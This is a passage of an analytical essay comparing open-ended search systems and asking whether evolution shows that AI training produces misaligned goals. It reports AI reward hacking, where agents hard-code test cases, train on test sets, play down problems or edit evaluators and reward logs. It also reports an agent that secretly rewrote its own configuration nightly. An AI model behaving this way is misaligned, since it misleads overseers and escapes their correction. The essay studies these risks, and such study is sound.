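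AC/DC evolves language models and tasks together, using filters to remove gibberish and impossible tasks. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) presents these filters as "Minimal Criteria Rather Than Objectives", but the same passage says that "model selection pressure" makes the models more sophisticated. A filter against gibberish couldn't make them more sophisticated on its own, so some further rule must favour some of the models that pass.

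### The best in each niche

Quality-diversity methods keep a performance score but limit competition to candidates that behave alike. In MAP-Elites, the version that Kumar and colleagues use, the experimenter divides the behaviour space into cells, and the archive holds at most one candidate per cell. The program picks a candidate from the archive at random, mutates it and runs the result. The mutant enters the cell that matches its behaviour if the cell is empty or the mutant scores higher than the current occupant.

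On the ten-metre track, the cells could be one metre long and the score could be energy saved. A robot that stops at 5.2 metres and uses 30 joules would replace one that stops at 5.7 metres and uses 40 joules, because both are in the same cell. It would not replace a robot that stops at 9.1 metres and uses 90 joules, because that robot is in a different cell.

The score that a newcomer has to beat changes during the run, but in any one cell it can only rise. The programmer has supplied the fixed scale of improvement that Price hoped to find in Fisher's theorem. Each robot also has a more stable standard than in novelty search, because "stop in the sixth metre and use little energy" means the same at generation 41 as at generation 40.

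### Tasks that change with the learner

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues built in 2019, evolves terrains together with simulated walkers. Each walker trains on its own terrain. The program creates new terrains through small mutations and periodically tests walkers on one another's terrains. Hughes and colleagues report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that these transfers eventually produce walkers that can cross terrains too difficult for direct training.

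In POET, a new terrain must be neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Suppose they must be able to cover between 20% and 80% of it. At first, a course with low stumps might qualify while one with wide ditches does not. Once the walkers can jump, the ditches qualify and the stumps are too easy. The rule and the reward for getting across have not changed, which is why, according to *TerraLingua*, POET still optimises an objective that its designers specified in advance. This is true of the walkers, but no particular terrain is the goal. The process levels off once the walkers can cross every terrain the program can describe.

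In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a language model to help choose an agent's tasks. In one experiment, the agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and earns a reward of 1 for completing its current task. The system favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. But an agent can keep making progress on pointless tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Zhang and colleagues think formulas for novelty or diversity can't solve this, because agents find trivial ways to satisfy them. Instead, they ask the language model which tasks people would find interesting and multiply the weight of the boring ones by 0.001.

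Suppose "collect four wood" has a weight of 0.3 and "make a stone pickaxe" has a weight of 0.1. Without the language model, the agent would practise collecting wood 75% of the time. If the model labels collecting wood as boring, the task's weight falls to 0.0003 and its share of the practice falls to about 0.3%. The agent still earns reward only for completing its current task, regardless of how interesting the task is.

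The model's answers change as the agent learns, because they depend on what the agent can already do, but the model and its instructions stay the same. The instructions give the ultimate goal as "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible". In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the designers wrote their ideal objective into the part of the system that sets the explicit incentives.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

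In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolve coding agents that modify their own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. It starts with one agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that lets the model use tools. In each round, a parent agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a child. The system then tests the child on a coding benchmark.

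A child agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, which is a minimal criterion. Its benchmark score affected how likely it was to become a parent. After 80 rounds, performance had risen from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark. The agents could rewrite their own tools and working methods, but not the benchmark, the rules of the archive or how the program chose parents.

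In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure they use to produce new agents. They first evolved agents to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design rewards for robots. They then used these agents to produce graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best graders typically scored 0.63, while those produced by the starting agent scored 0. Transferring only the evolved procedure for producing new agents gave a score of 0.62, so the agents had become better at improving agents.

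Parent selection follows a fixed formula. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.27, so the program is nearly three times as likely to choose it. If other agents later raise m to 0.6, this agent's weight falls to 0.12, although its code and its score are the same as before.

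Apart from some preliminary experiments with parent selection, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents edit the formula, the tasks or the evaluator, partly to stop them from gaming the evaluation. If agents could edit the evaluator, an agent that made it award full marks would have many children, and so would descendants that kept the change. Once every agent had full marks, the benchmark would no longer affect which agents reproduced. The system would then keep whatever could produce working children, which would make it rather like Tierra.

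According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. A mediocre agent can therefore be worth keeping because its descendants do well, and its standing can change even when the agent itself no longer does.

### Opponents and rewards that evolve

Kumar and colleagues study a criterion that changes because the competition does. They use a language model to evolve "warriors" for Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to make each other crash. In round t, they look for the warrior

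wₜ = the w that maximises the average of Fitness(w; w₀, …, wₜ₋₁),

which means the one that does best in a battle with all the earlier champions. A warrior that would have won round 3 may therefore lose round 10.

But the criterion changes less each round, because the newest champion makes up half the opposition in round 2 and only a twentieth in round 20. A warrior evolved against a single opponent defeated only about 28% of a set of human-written warriors. With more rounds, the champions became better against human-written warriors in general, and champions from separate runs behaved more alike, so a criterion that changes every round can still produce similar results from run to run. Keeping the old champions in the battle helps, because it prevents cycles like the one in Sotala's toxin-making bacteria.

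Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, go further and evolve the reward functions. Each individual in their system pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with a policy trained to maximise it. The system tests every policy on every reward function in the population. An individual survives if its policy does better than random behaviour and no other policy does better on its reward function. One language model then analyses the results and selects what kinds of reward function to try next, and a second writes them.

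Suppose policy A scores 8 on its own reward function, and policy B, trained on a different reward function, scores 9 on A's. A and its reward function disappear, although A learned its task fairly well and would have survived in a population without B. Training pushes a policy towards a high score on its own reward function, but the policy survives only if no other policy scores higher on that function. In tests on a card game and three simulated control tasks, the final policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model. The survival rule, environment and training procedure stayed the same in every generation.

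The system in *EvoRubrics* (2026) probably comes closest to having no fixed standard for its products. One language model writes answers, another writes the rubrics for scoring them, and the two train together. A variant with no external supervision still improved. *EvoRubrics* warns that the rubrics may drift towards overly narrow criteria, and that two models built from the same original may amplify each other's biases. Calling the change in rubrics "drift" presupposes a standard outside the system, presumably what its designers wanted from it. Other systems that train on their own output keep an external check. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), AZR and R-Zero generate their own problems but validate the results with a fixed mechanism.

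### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness without mentioning selection at all. Their definition concerns an observer who watches a system's products appear one after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error about product T after seeing the first t products, and let E be an average over chance. The system is novel if

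for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later product that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

which means that seeing more of the earlier products always makes a given later one easier to predict. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

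Suppose an observer who has seen t products predicts product T with an error of T − t. After ten products, the error is 10 for the 20th product and 20 for the 30th, so the system is novel. After 15 products, the error for the 20th falls to 5, so the system is also learnable. A television that shows random static is not novel, because once the observer has recognised the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it may stay surprising, but watching for longer doesn't help the observer predict what comes next.

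Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and also describe open-ended systems as having no fixed objective, which the definition doesn't imply. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, but once it was playing against itself, its training always rewarded the same thing, winning at Go.

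Open-endedness in this sense also describes a system rather than giving it a goal. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. They imagine an oracle that already knows perfect play and judges AlphaZero's strategies by how often they beat its own. The oracle would never find them novel. The same training run would therefore be open-ended to a human expert but not to the oracle, although AlphaZero would play exactly the same moves. By contrast, turning a thermostat's dial changes when the heating comes on. Hughes and colleagues answer the worry about subjectivity by saying that their definition is objective once someone has chosen the observer, and that all reasonable observers might agree in the long run. Both points may be right, but a system can have an objective property, as a mountain has a height, without that property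 being its goal.

The situation is different when an observer's judgment affects what the system does next. Hughes and colleagues call such an observer a "proxy observer". OMNI's language model is one, because replacing it would change which tasks the agent practises. *TerraLingua* also has a language model that looks for interesting developments, the "AI Anthropologist", but it only reads the records. Replacing it would change the reports but not what happens to the agents.

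Even with a proxy observer, open-endedness can't be a standard for individual products, because both inequalities apply to a whole sequence. They also require the sequence to continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. For AdA, an agent that trains on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, the limit is about a month of training, after which it produces less and less novelty.

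### Where the fixed rule is

| System | What it scores at one step | What stays fixed | Who fixed it | What helps a single product survive or reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Only errors, for the reaper | Instruction set, time slicer, reaper | Ray | Copying itself quickly among the programs present |
| Minimal-criterion search | Pass or fail | The threshold | The experimenter | Passing, and having offspring that pass |
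| MAP-Elites | Performance within a cell | The score and the cells | The experimenter | Beating the occupant of its cell |
| POET | A walker's progress, and a terrain's difficulty | The reward and the limits on difficulty | The designers | For a walker, crossing its terrain; for a terrain, suiting the current walkers |
| OMNI | Task success, recent progress and interestingness | The reward, the language model and its instructions | The designers and the model's developers | Completing the current task |
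| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tasks solved | The benchmark and the rule for choosing parents | The benchmark's makers and the experimenters | A high score and few existing children |
| Hyperagents | Performance on set tasks | The evaluator, the tasks and (in the main experiments) the rule for choosing parents | The experimenters | A high score and few existing children |
| Digital Red Queen | Success against all earlier champions | The rules of Core War and of the contest | The experimenters | Beating many kinds of opponent |
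| Habitats | Every policy on every reward function | The survival rule and the training procedure | The designers | Being the best policy on its own reward function |
| EvoRubrics | Answers, by the current rubric | The training procedure | The designers | Satisfying the current rubric |

Every system in the table has some fixed part. Zhang and colleagues make this point about self-modifying programs, which always run on some hardware and in some environment. But a fixed part should count as a criterion only if we can use it to evaluate a product. Otherwise, gravity would be a criterion of natural selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark defines a score even for an agent that nobody has built yet. The rules of Digital Red Queen and Habitats do the same for a new warrior or policy, given a list of its competitors. Tierra's instruction set doesn't, so to find out how a new program would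 do there, we would have to release it and count its copies, after choosing a period and a measure, as with fitness in biology.

By this test, Tierra and the world of *TerraLingua* have no fixed criterion for success at reproducing, apart from the reaper's slight bias towards programs that make few errors. EvoRubrics has no fixed criterion for a good answer, but it trains the model that writes the criteria in a fixed way. The other systems all have a fixed criterion. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is an ordinary benchmark that self-modification doesn't change. In POET, part of it is in the rule for accepting terrains rather than in the terrain, and in OMNI, part of it is in a language model's judgement. In Habitats, it is in the rule that decides which reward functions survive rather than in the reward function.

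Lacking a fixed criterion is also different from being open-ended. AlphaGo kept surprising experts during self-play even though its criterion was fixed. Tierra had almost no fixed criterion, but each of its runs eventually stopped producing anything significantly new.

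## What the products can be misaligned with

We can compare a search's product with the rule that selected it, with what somebody hoped to get from the search, or with the interests of the people it affects. Some of these comparisons still make sense when others don't. For example, anyone who ran Tierra hoping for endless novelty was disappointed, whether or not Tierra had a criterion of its own.

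### Three levels and the gaps between them

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective of a search, its explicit incentives and the agent incentives of its products. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner, which we can use for all three. Its owner wants a clean flat with nothing broken. This is the ideal objective, which implicitly includes not causing harm. The maker rewards the robot for each bit of dirt it collects, so collecting dirt is the explicit incentive. Whatever the trained robot in effect pursues is its agent incentive. Any two of these can differ:

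- **Ideal objective and explicit incentive.** The robot might discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. It is doing exactly what the reward encourages, and the flat stays dirty.
- **Explicit incentive and agent incentive.** Suppose most of the dirt in the training flats was near the front door. The robot may have learned to go to front doors, so it collects little in a flat where the dirt is in the kitchen.
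- **Ideal objective and agent incentive.** This is the gap the owner notices. Either of the other gaps can cause it, but they can also cancel out. A robot that simply learned to leave floors clean, and would not puncture its bag even if it could, has departed from its reward in the owner's favour.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more often a guess about what kind of pressure will lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to setting the rules of an economy. When novelty search was run in the hard maze, for example, the experimenters wanted a robot at the exit, the algorithm rewarded unusual stopping places, and each robot went wherever its network took it. All three levels differed, yet the experimenters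 got what they wanted in 39 of 40 runs. A difference between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive is therefore a fault only when the incentive produces something the designer didn't want.

Ecoffet and colleagues think this indirectness makes open-ended search harder to control, and they suggest ways to measure how much harder. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random seeds and see how far the results diverge. They could also train a controller that takes an exact statement of the ideal objective and chooses explicit incentives to achieve it. The second experiment makes sense only if there is an ideal objective, and difficulty controlling the search doesn't mean there isn't one. Rohin Shah takes a similar view in *Alignment Newsletter #115*. He expects safety work on open-ended search to face the same problems as work on ordinary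 reinforcement learning, but to differ in difficulty.

### Whether departing from evolution was good

Ecoffet and colleagues also apply their three levels to biological evolution. They treat it as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial general intelligence, which is what some researchers would want from an artificial search modelled on evolution. Evolution produced intelligence even though its explicit incentive is only to survive and reproduce.

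Ecoffet and colleagues think it was good that human desires then diverged from the explicit incentive. Reason at first helped people survive and reproduce, but people could also use it to ask where their desires came from and whether to act on them. A society that devoted everything to reproduction would abandon creativity, justice and love as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans can "transcend" what selection rewarded.

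This argument is circular because it judges human departures by human values, and another product could judge itself just as favourably. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If a search that rewarded something else had produced this machine, the machine would also prefer its own goal to the one the search rewarded. We can avoid the circle by using the ideal objective as the standard, since a world full of paperclips isn't beneficial. But then a departure from the explicit incentive is good or bad because of its results, and we can't tell which from the departure alone.

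The argument also exaggerates how much of human morality departs from what natural selection favored. Parents' love for their children probably spread because loved children were more likely to survive, and it still helps children survive.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim that other searches would produce equally good results, and they accept that a very capable agent could pursue something worthless. They also suggest that if objective moral truths exist, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reach them by reasoning, but whether such truths exist is disputed.

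### Alignment without a fixed objective

Sheth and colleagues say that open-ended systems have no fixed objective. Yet their analogy for how such systems go wrong is evolution, which they say optimises inclusive fitness. They think alignment must concern how the process encodes, amplifies and transforms values as it runs, rather than matching an objective.

Sheth and colleagues' claims about objectives and evolution are consistent if "objective" means a reward that a designer wrote down. They also say that a system's drives may diverge from the "implicit incentives" of the process, which can exist even if nobody specified a reward. For example, Tierra favoured short programs although nobody had written that preference into the code. Evolution can then illustrate a gap between what selection favoured and what its products pursue, provided that "optimises inclusive fitness" is shorthand for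 favouring traits that raised inclusive fitness under particular conditions.

However, Sheth and colleagues' formal definition of alignment concerns a different gap. Let L(Mₜ, Aₛ) be the "alignment loss" that an observer, as they are at time t, assigns to the product that appears at a later time s. A lower loss means better agreement with human values. The product counts as aligned if

E[L(Mₜ, Aₛ)] ≤ ε,

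where E is an average over chance and ε is the highest acceptable loss. Certification fails if some still later product, Aᵤ, has

E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)] > ε.

Suppose the limit is 0.1, the 20th product has a loss of 0.04 and the 50th has a loss of 0.3. An overseer who approved the system based on the 20th product would have judged that product correctly but failed to anticipate that a later one would exceed the limit. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that this definition does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because somebody also has to supply the human values.

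Their position is coherent, but evolution isn't an example of misalignment in the sense they define. A couple who use contraception depart from what selection favoured, but their loss by human values may be very low. A warlord who fathers hundreds of children by force reproduces very successfully, but his loss by human values is very high. Evolution can show how a process gives its products goals that nobody chose, but the alignment loss of those goals is a separate question.

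Their definition also judges both products by the observer's standards at time t. This matters because Sheth and colleagues worry that long exposure to a system's output could change what people value. Suppose that by the time the 50th product appears, people have become used to such products and would give it a loss of only 0.05. Certification has then failed by the old standard but not the new one. If the system manipulated people into accepting its products, the old standard seems better. But people also change their values for good reasons, and the definition doesn't distinguish such changes from manipulation. Anyone who takes human values as the target has to specify whose values and at what time.

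Sometimes the target is simply what a user asked for. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and that nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. We can compare the agent's later behaviour with its user's request without deciding whether a process that rewrites its own instructions has an objective.

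Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn that advanced systems might learn goals that are misaligned with human interests and pursue those goals outside the conditions of their training. Interests aren't quite the same as values, since people can value habits that harm them, but neither depends on what the search was selecting for.

### Five possible targets

Novelty search might produce a maze robot whose ancestors reproduced because they stopped in a corner where few robots had stopped before. They reached it by turning left at every wall. If a museum then built a physical copy to guide visitors to the exit, the copy could lead them into a storeroom by turning left at every wall. The table compares this robot with a human being.

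| Possible target | Is misalignment defined for the maze robot? | Is misalignment defined for a human being? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criterion | Yes, for a given generation, but no robot pursues novelty | Only once somebody chooses a measure of fitness, an ecology and a period |
| Archive-level objective | No, only for the archive as a whole | No, because natural selection keeps no archive |
| Selected function | Yes, for an inherited tendency such as turning left at walls | Yes, for each trait, but not for the whole person |
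| Designer's intent | Yes, once somebody wants this particular robot to do something | No, because natural selection has no designer |
| Interests of those affected | Yes, once the robot can affect somebody | Yes |

No robot in the population pursues novelty, so calling one of them misaligned with the selection criterion doesn't distinguish it from the others. For a human being, we might choose as the measure the number of grown children that person could expect to have in a band of foragers. Comparing the person's goals with that measure then makes sense, and hardly anybody has it as their goal.

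Comparing the robot's behaviour with its selected function is more informative. The function of turning left is to bring the robot to its corner, and in the museum it no longer does so. This comparison doesn't require the robot to have goals, which is useful because such a simple robot may not have any. But calling the robot misaligned in this sense means only that one of its tendencies no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it.

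The designer's intent can apply to a whole search or to one product. In the original experiment, a run succeeded if any robot reached the exit, so a robot that stopped in a dead end didn't go against anyone's intentions. But the museum wants this particular robot to reach the exit.

People can also have intentions for products that nobody designed. Ecoffet and colleagues mention foxes that breeders tamed in only 30 generations, and cane toads, which people released in Australia to deal with a problem. The toads did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem. Their behaviour was normal for toads but didn't match what people wanted from them. Similarly, an employee can fail to share an employer's aims, whether or not evolution had an aim.

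Finally, the robot could do what the museum wants and still harm people, for example by knocking over a child on the way to the exit. Humans also pursue goals that conflict with other people's interests. We usually call this selfish or cruel rather than misaligned, but in both cases we are comparing what an agent does with the interests of the people it affects.

A product can match one of these targets because it misses another. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AI systems routinely hard-code test cases, train on test sets and play down problems in order to score well. It says this behaviour increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. A fitness-seeking system is closer to the selection criterion than its developers want. Calling both humans and such systems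 "misaligned" without naming a target uses one word for opposite faults, since humans care too little about what selection rewarded and these systems care too much.

### The evolution claim without a goal for evolution

We can restate the weak version of the argument from evolution, which Sotala accepts, as a claim about proxies:

1. A tendency spread because, under the conditions of the time, it had a certain effect.
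2. Conditions changed, and the tendency no longer has that effect, or has it much less often.
3. The products of selection still have the tendency.

Sexual desire since the invention of contraception fits all three statements, and none of them requires "fitness" to name a single quantity.

The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* helps explain why selection produced proxies instead of a desire for inclusive fitness. No brain had a concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Inclusive fitness is even harder to grasp, because it depends on the variation that relatives share within a breeding population, not on the total share of genes in common, which is 95% even between humans and chimpanzees. Selection could favour only desires for things that brains could recognise, such as food, partners and children.

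The same account works for trained systems. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* examines which motives would cause training to select them. Suppose an AI system wants the reward number stored in its log files to be high. If it edits the log, the number used in training stays the same, so training doesn't favour the motive. But if its best option is to pass the tests, both numbers go up, and training does favour it. If, after training, a system with this motive becomes able to edit the log, it has a reason to stop trying to pass the tests, although what it wants hasn't changed.

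The restated claim predicts what products will do when a proxy no longer has its old effect. People who want sex will use contraception, which they would refuse if they wanted as many births as possible. The claim would be wrong about a tendency that had spread for some other reason, or that the products gave up, without further selection or training, when it stopped having its old effect. Some tendencies do adjust in this way, such as growing a thick coat only in cold weather. So new conditions cause a mismatch only if they break the connection between the proxy and the effect.

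To test the claim fairly, we also have to name the proxy before we look at what people do. Otherwise, we could call whatever they do the proxy, and no evidence could count against the claim.

### Byrnes's two claims

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends an even more modest position in the discussion under *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*. He separates two claims:

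- **Claim A:** If a learning algorithm has X as its reward function, the models it trains will not necessarily explicitly desire X.
- **Claim B:** Claim A is true even of a model that fully understands X and knows that this algorithm created it.

Byrnes thinks every animal illustrates Claim A. For most animals this is trivial, because they can't explicitly desire inclusive fitness without knowing what it is. He thinks humans are the only example of Claim B.

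The words "not necessarily" make both claims easy to establish and hard to refute. A single trained model that doesn't desire X is enough to establish Claim A. The simulated mouse that ran to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese is one example, and it doesn't involve natural selection. Refuting Claim A would require showing that training on X always produces a desire for X.

The mouse can't be used to test Claim B, because it understood nothing about its training. Humans understand natural selection, but it is doubtful that natural selection has a reward function X. We can still test Claim B on each candidate for X. Many people understand expected lifetime offspring, long-run growth rate and inclusive fitness, but hardly any make one of these their main goal. Similarly, if a train is late by every proposed timetable, we can call it late without deciding which timetable is correct.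 However, this works only for the candidates on the list, and many people would want X if it were the survival of humanity.

Claim B predicts that people can understand where a desire came from and still have it. If understanding always replaced the desire, everyone who finished a course in evolutionary biology would want to donate sperm or eggs. A few graduates who didn't want to would be enough to support Byrnes.

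But Claim B could be true even if nearly every trained model wanted X. A developer can't use it to estimate how likely a model is to want X, and humans are a poor guide to that probability. Unlike our ancestors, a language model may be able to understand the purpose of its training while the training is still shaping its motives, and the fitness-seeking that Redwood Research describes suggests that some models do move towards X.

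### Which organisms count as evolution's results

tailcalled's post, where Byrnes made these claims, raises the question of why humans should represent evolution's results when they don't come first by number, mass or energy flow. tailcalled thought that humans would have to be "winners" of evolution in some sense for their history to show that alignment is difficult. Otherwise, species with less agency might be a more relevant comparison. Byrnes replied that neither of his claims depends on humans having won anything, and asked what bacteria and trees had to do with the argument. tailcalled answered that the idea was still incomplete and not meant as a rebuttal.

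Byrnes is right about his own claims, which need only one example, however rare. But the weighting matters to anyone who claims that searches *usually* produce products with other goals. There are about 10¹⁸ individuals of *Pelagibacter communis* for every human, so if we count individual organisms, almost none of evolution's products understand their origin and pursue something else. Humans are the only species that understands its origin, and they mostly do pursue something else. Someone who worries about highly capable AI has a good reason to count only species that understand their origin, since such systems would too, but a single species can't show what usually happens.

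Another commenter imagined a game in which a stable 90% of players use strategy A and 10% use strategy B, and argued that it would be silly to ask which strategy is the goal of the game. tailcalled replied that anyone who describes the players this way has already picked out A and B as worth attention. Both points count against inferring a target of selection from what survives. The trees in a forest show what selection favoured there, but not that selection's purpose was to produce trees.

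There is a similar choice between individuals and species. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell points out that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, so we should expect a given individual to fail to spread its genes. This is a good reason not to treat childlessness as evidence of misalignment. A salmon that a bear eats on the way upstream has no descendants, but it needn't have had any goal other than reproducing. Better evidence comes from what organisms do when they have the chance to reproduce, which is why Soares and Yudkowsky talk about sperm banks.

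Cannell prefers to judge alignment at the level of the species. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans, with extinction as complete failure. By this measure, the claim that humans are misaligned predicts a collapse in human numbers, and a population of eight billion is strong evidence against it so far. But this doesn't contradict the restated claim about proxies, because a species can flourish while its individual members want things that only happen to keep it going.

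### How far proxies drift

Soares argues that if an AI system's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include inclusive fitness, the future would not be particularly good. His reason is that the best option is often extreme, and two standards that agree about ordinary options tend to disagree about extreme ones. His conclusion is much stronger than Byrnes's claim, and in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* he asks people to keep it separate from the claim that humans don't maximise inclusive fitness.

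Suppose, for example, that a forager can choose between berries, with a sweetness of 3 and 50 calories, and honey, with a sweetness of 8 and 300 calories. The forager will choose honey whether they want sweetness or calories. If an artificial sweetener with a sweetness of 10 and no calories becomes available, a forager who wants sweetness will switch to it and starve, although it is only slightly sweeter than honey. An agent that can invent new options is more likely to find one like this, which is why Soares expects the gap to grow with ability.

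The strong claim makes predictions about humans. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that people with better technology will make even fewer copies of their genes, and that treatments that replace DNA would eventually become ubiquitous if they were safe and cheap. If people refused such treatments because they cared about their DNA, the second prediction would be wrong. A commenter on Soares's post suggests another test, which is whether humans colonise the galaxy. If they did, they would have increased their fitness more than any other animal has, through their intelligence.

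These tests could give conflicting results. Suppose our descendants fill the galaxy but have no DNA. They would have failed completely if we count copies of DNA, but succeeded if we count copies of heritable traits in any material. We can't use our history so far to choose between these measures, because the heritable traits that selection acted on in our ancestors were nearly always tied to DNA. Anyone testing the prediction should therefore choose the measure before seeing the result.

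The strong claim also moves from a gap between human motives and fitness to a gap between an AI system's goals and what is good for people. Natural selection has no interests, so the first gap did not in itself harm anyone. We might learn something from evolution about how far proxies can drift, but we need a separate argument to show that the drift would be bad for us. Soares and Yudkowsky supply one for AI systems by predicting that a system with a slight concern for friendliness would invent things that relate to friendliness as birth control relates to fitness, and that these would be worthless to us.

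Soares describes a common reply that an AI system would face some of the same pressures that made humans cooperative. Its mind would be limited, so it would have to work through subgoals that might resemble ours, and other agents would treat it better if they could understand and trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another occasion. Experiments on trained systems could help settle the disagreement. The strong claim would lose support if systems kept serving people's interests as they became more capable, even when they could gain by doing otherwise and no longer needed anyone's trust. Good behaviour that disappeared once systems had better ways to get what they wanted would be evidence for the claim.
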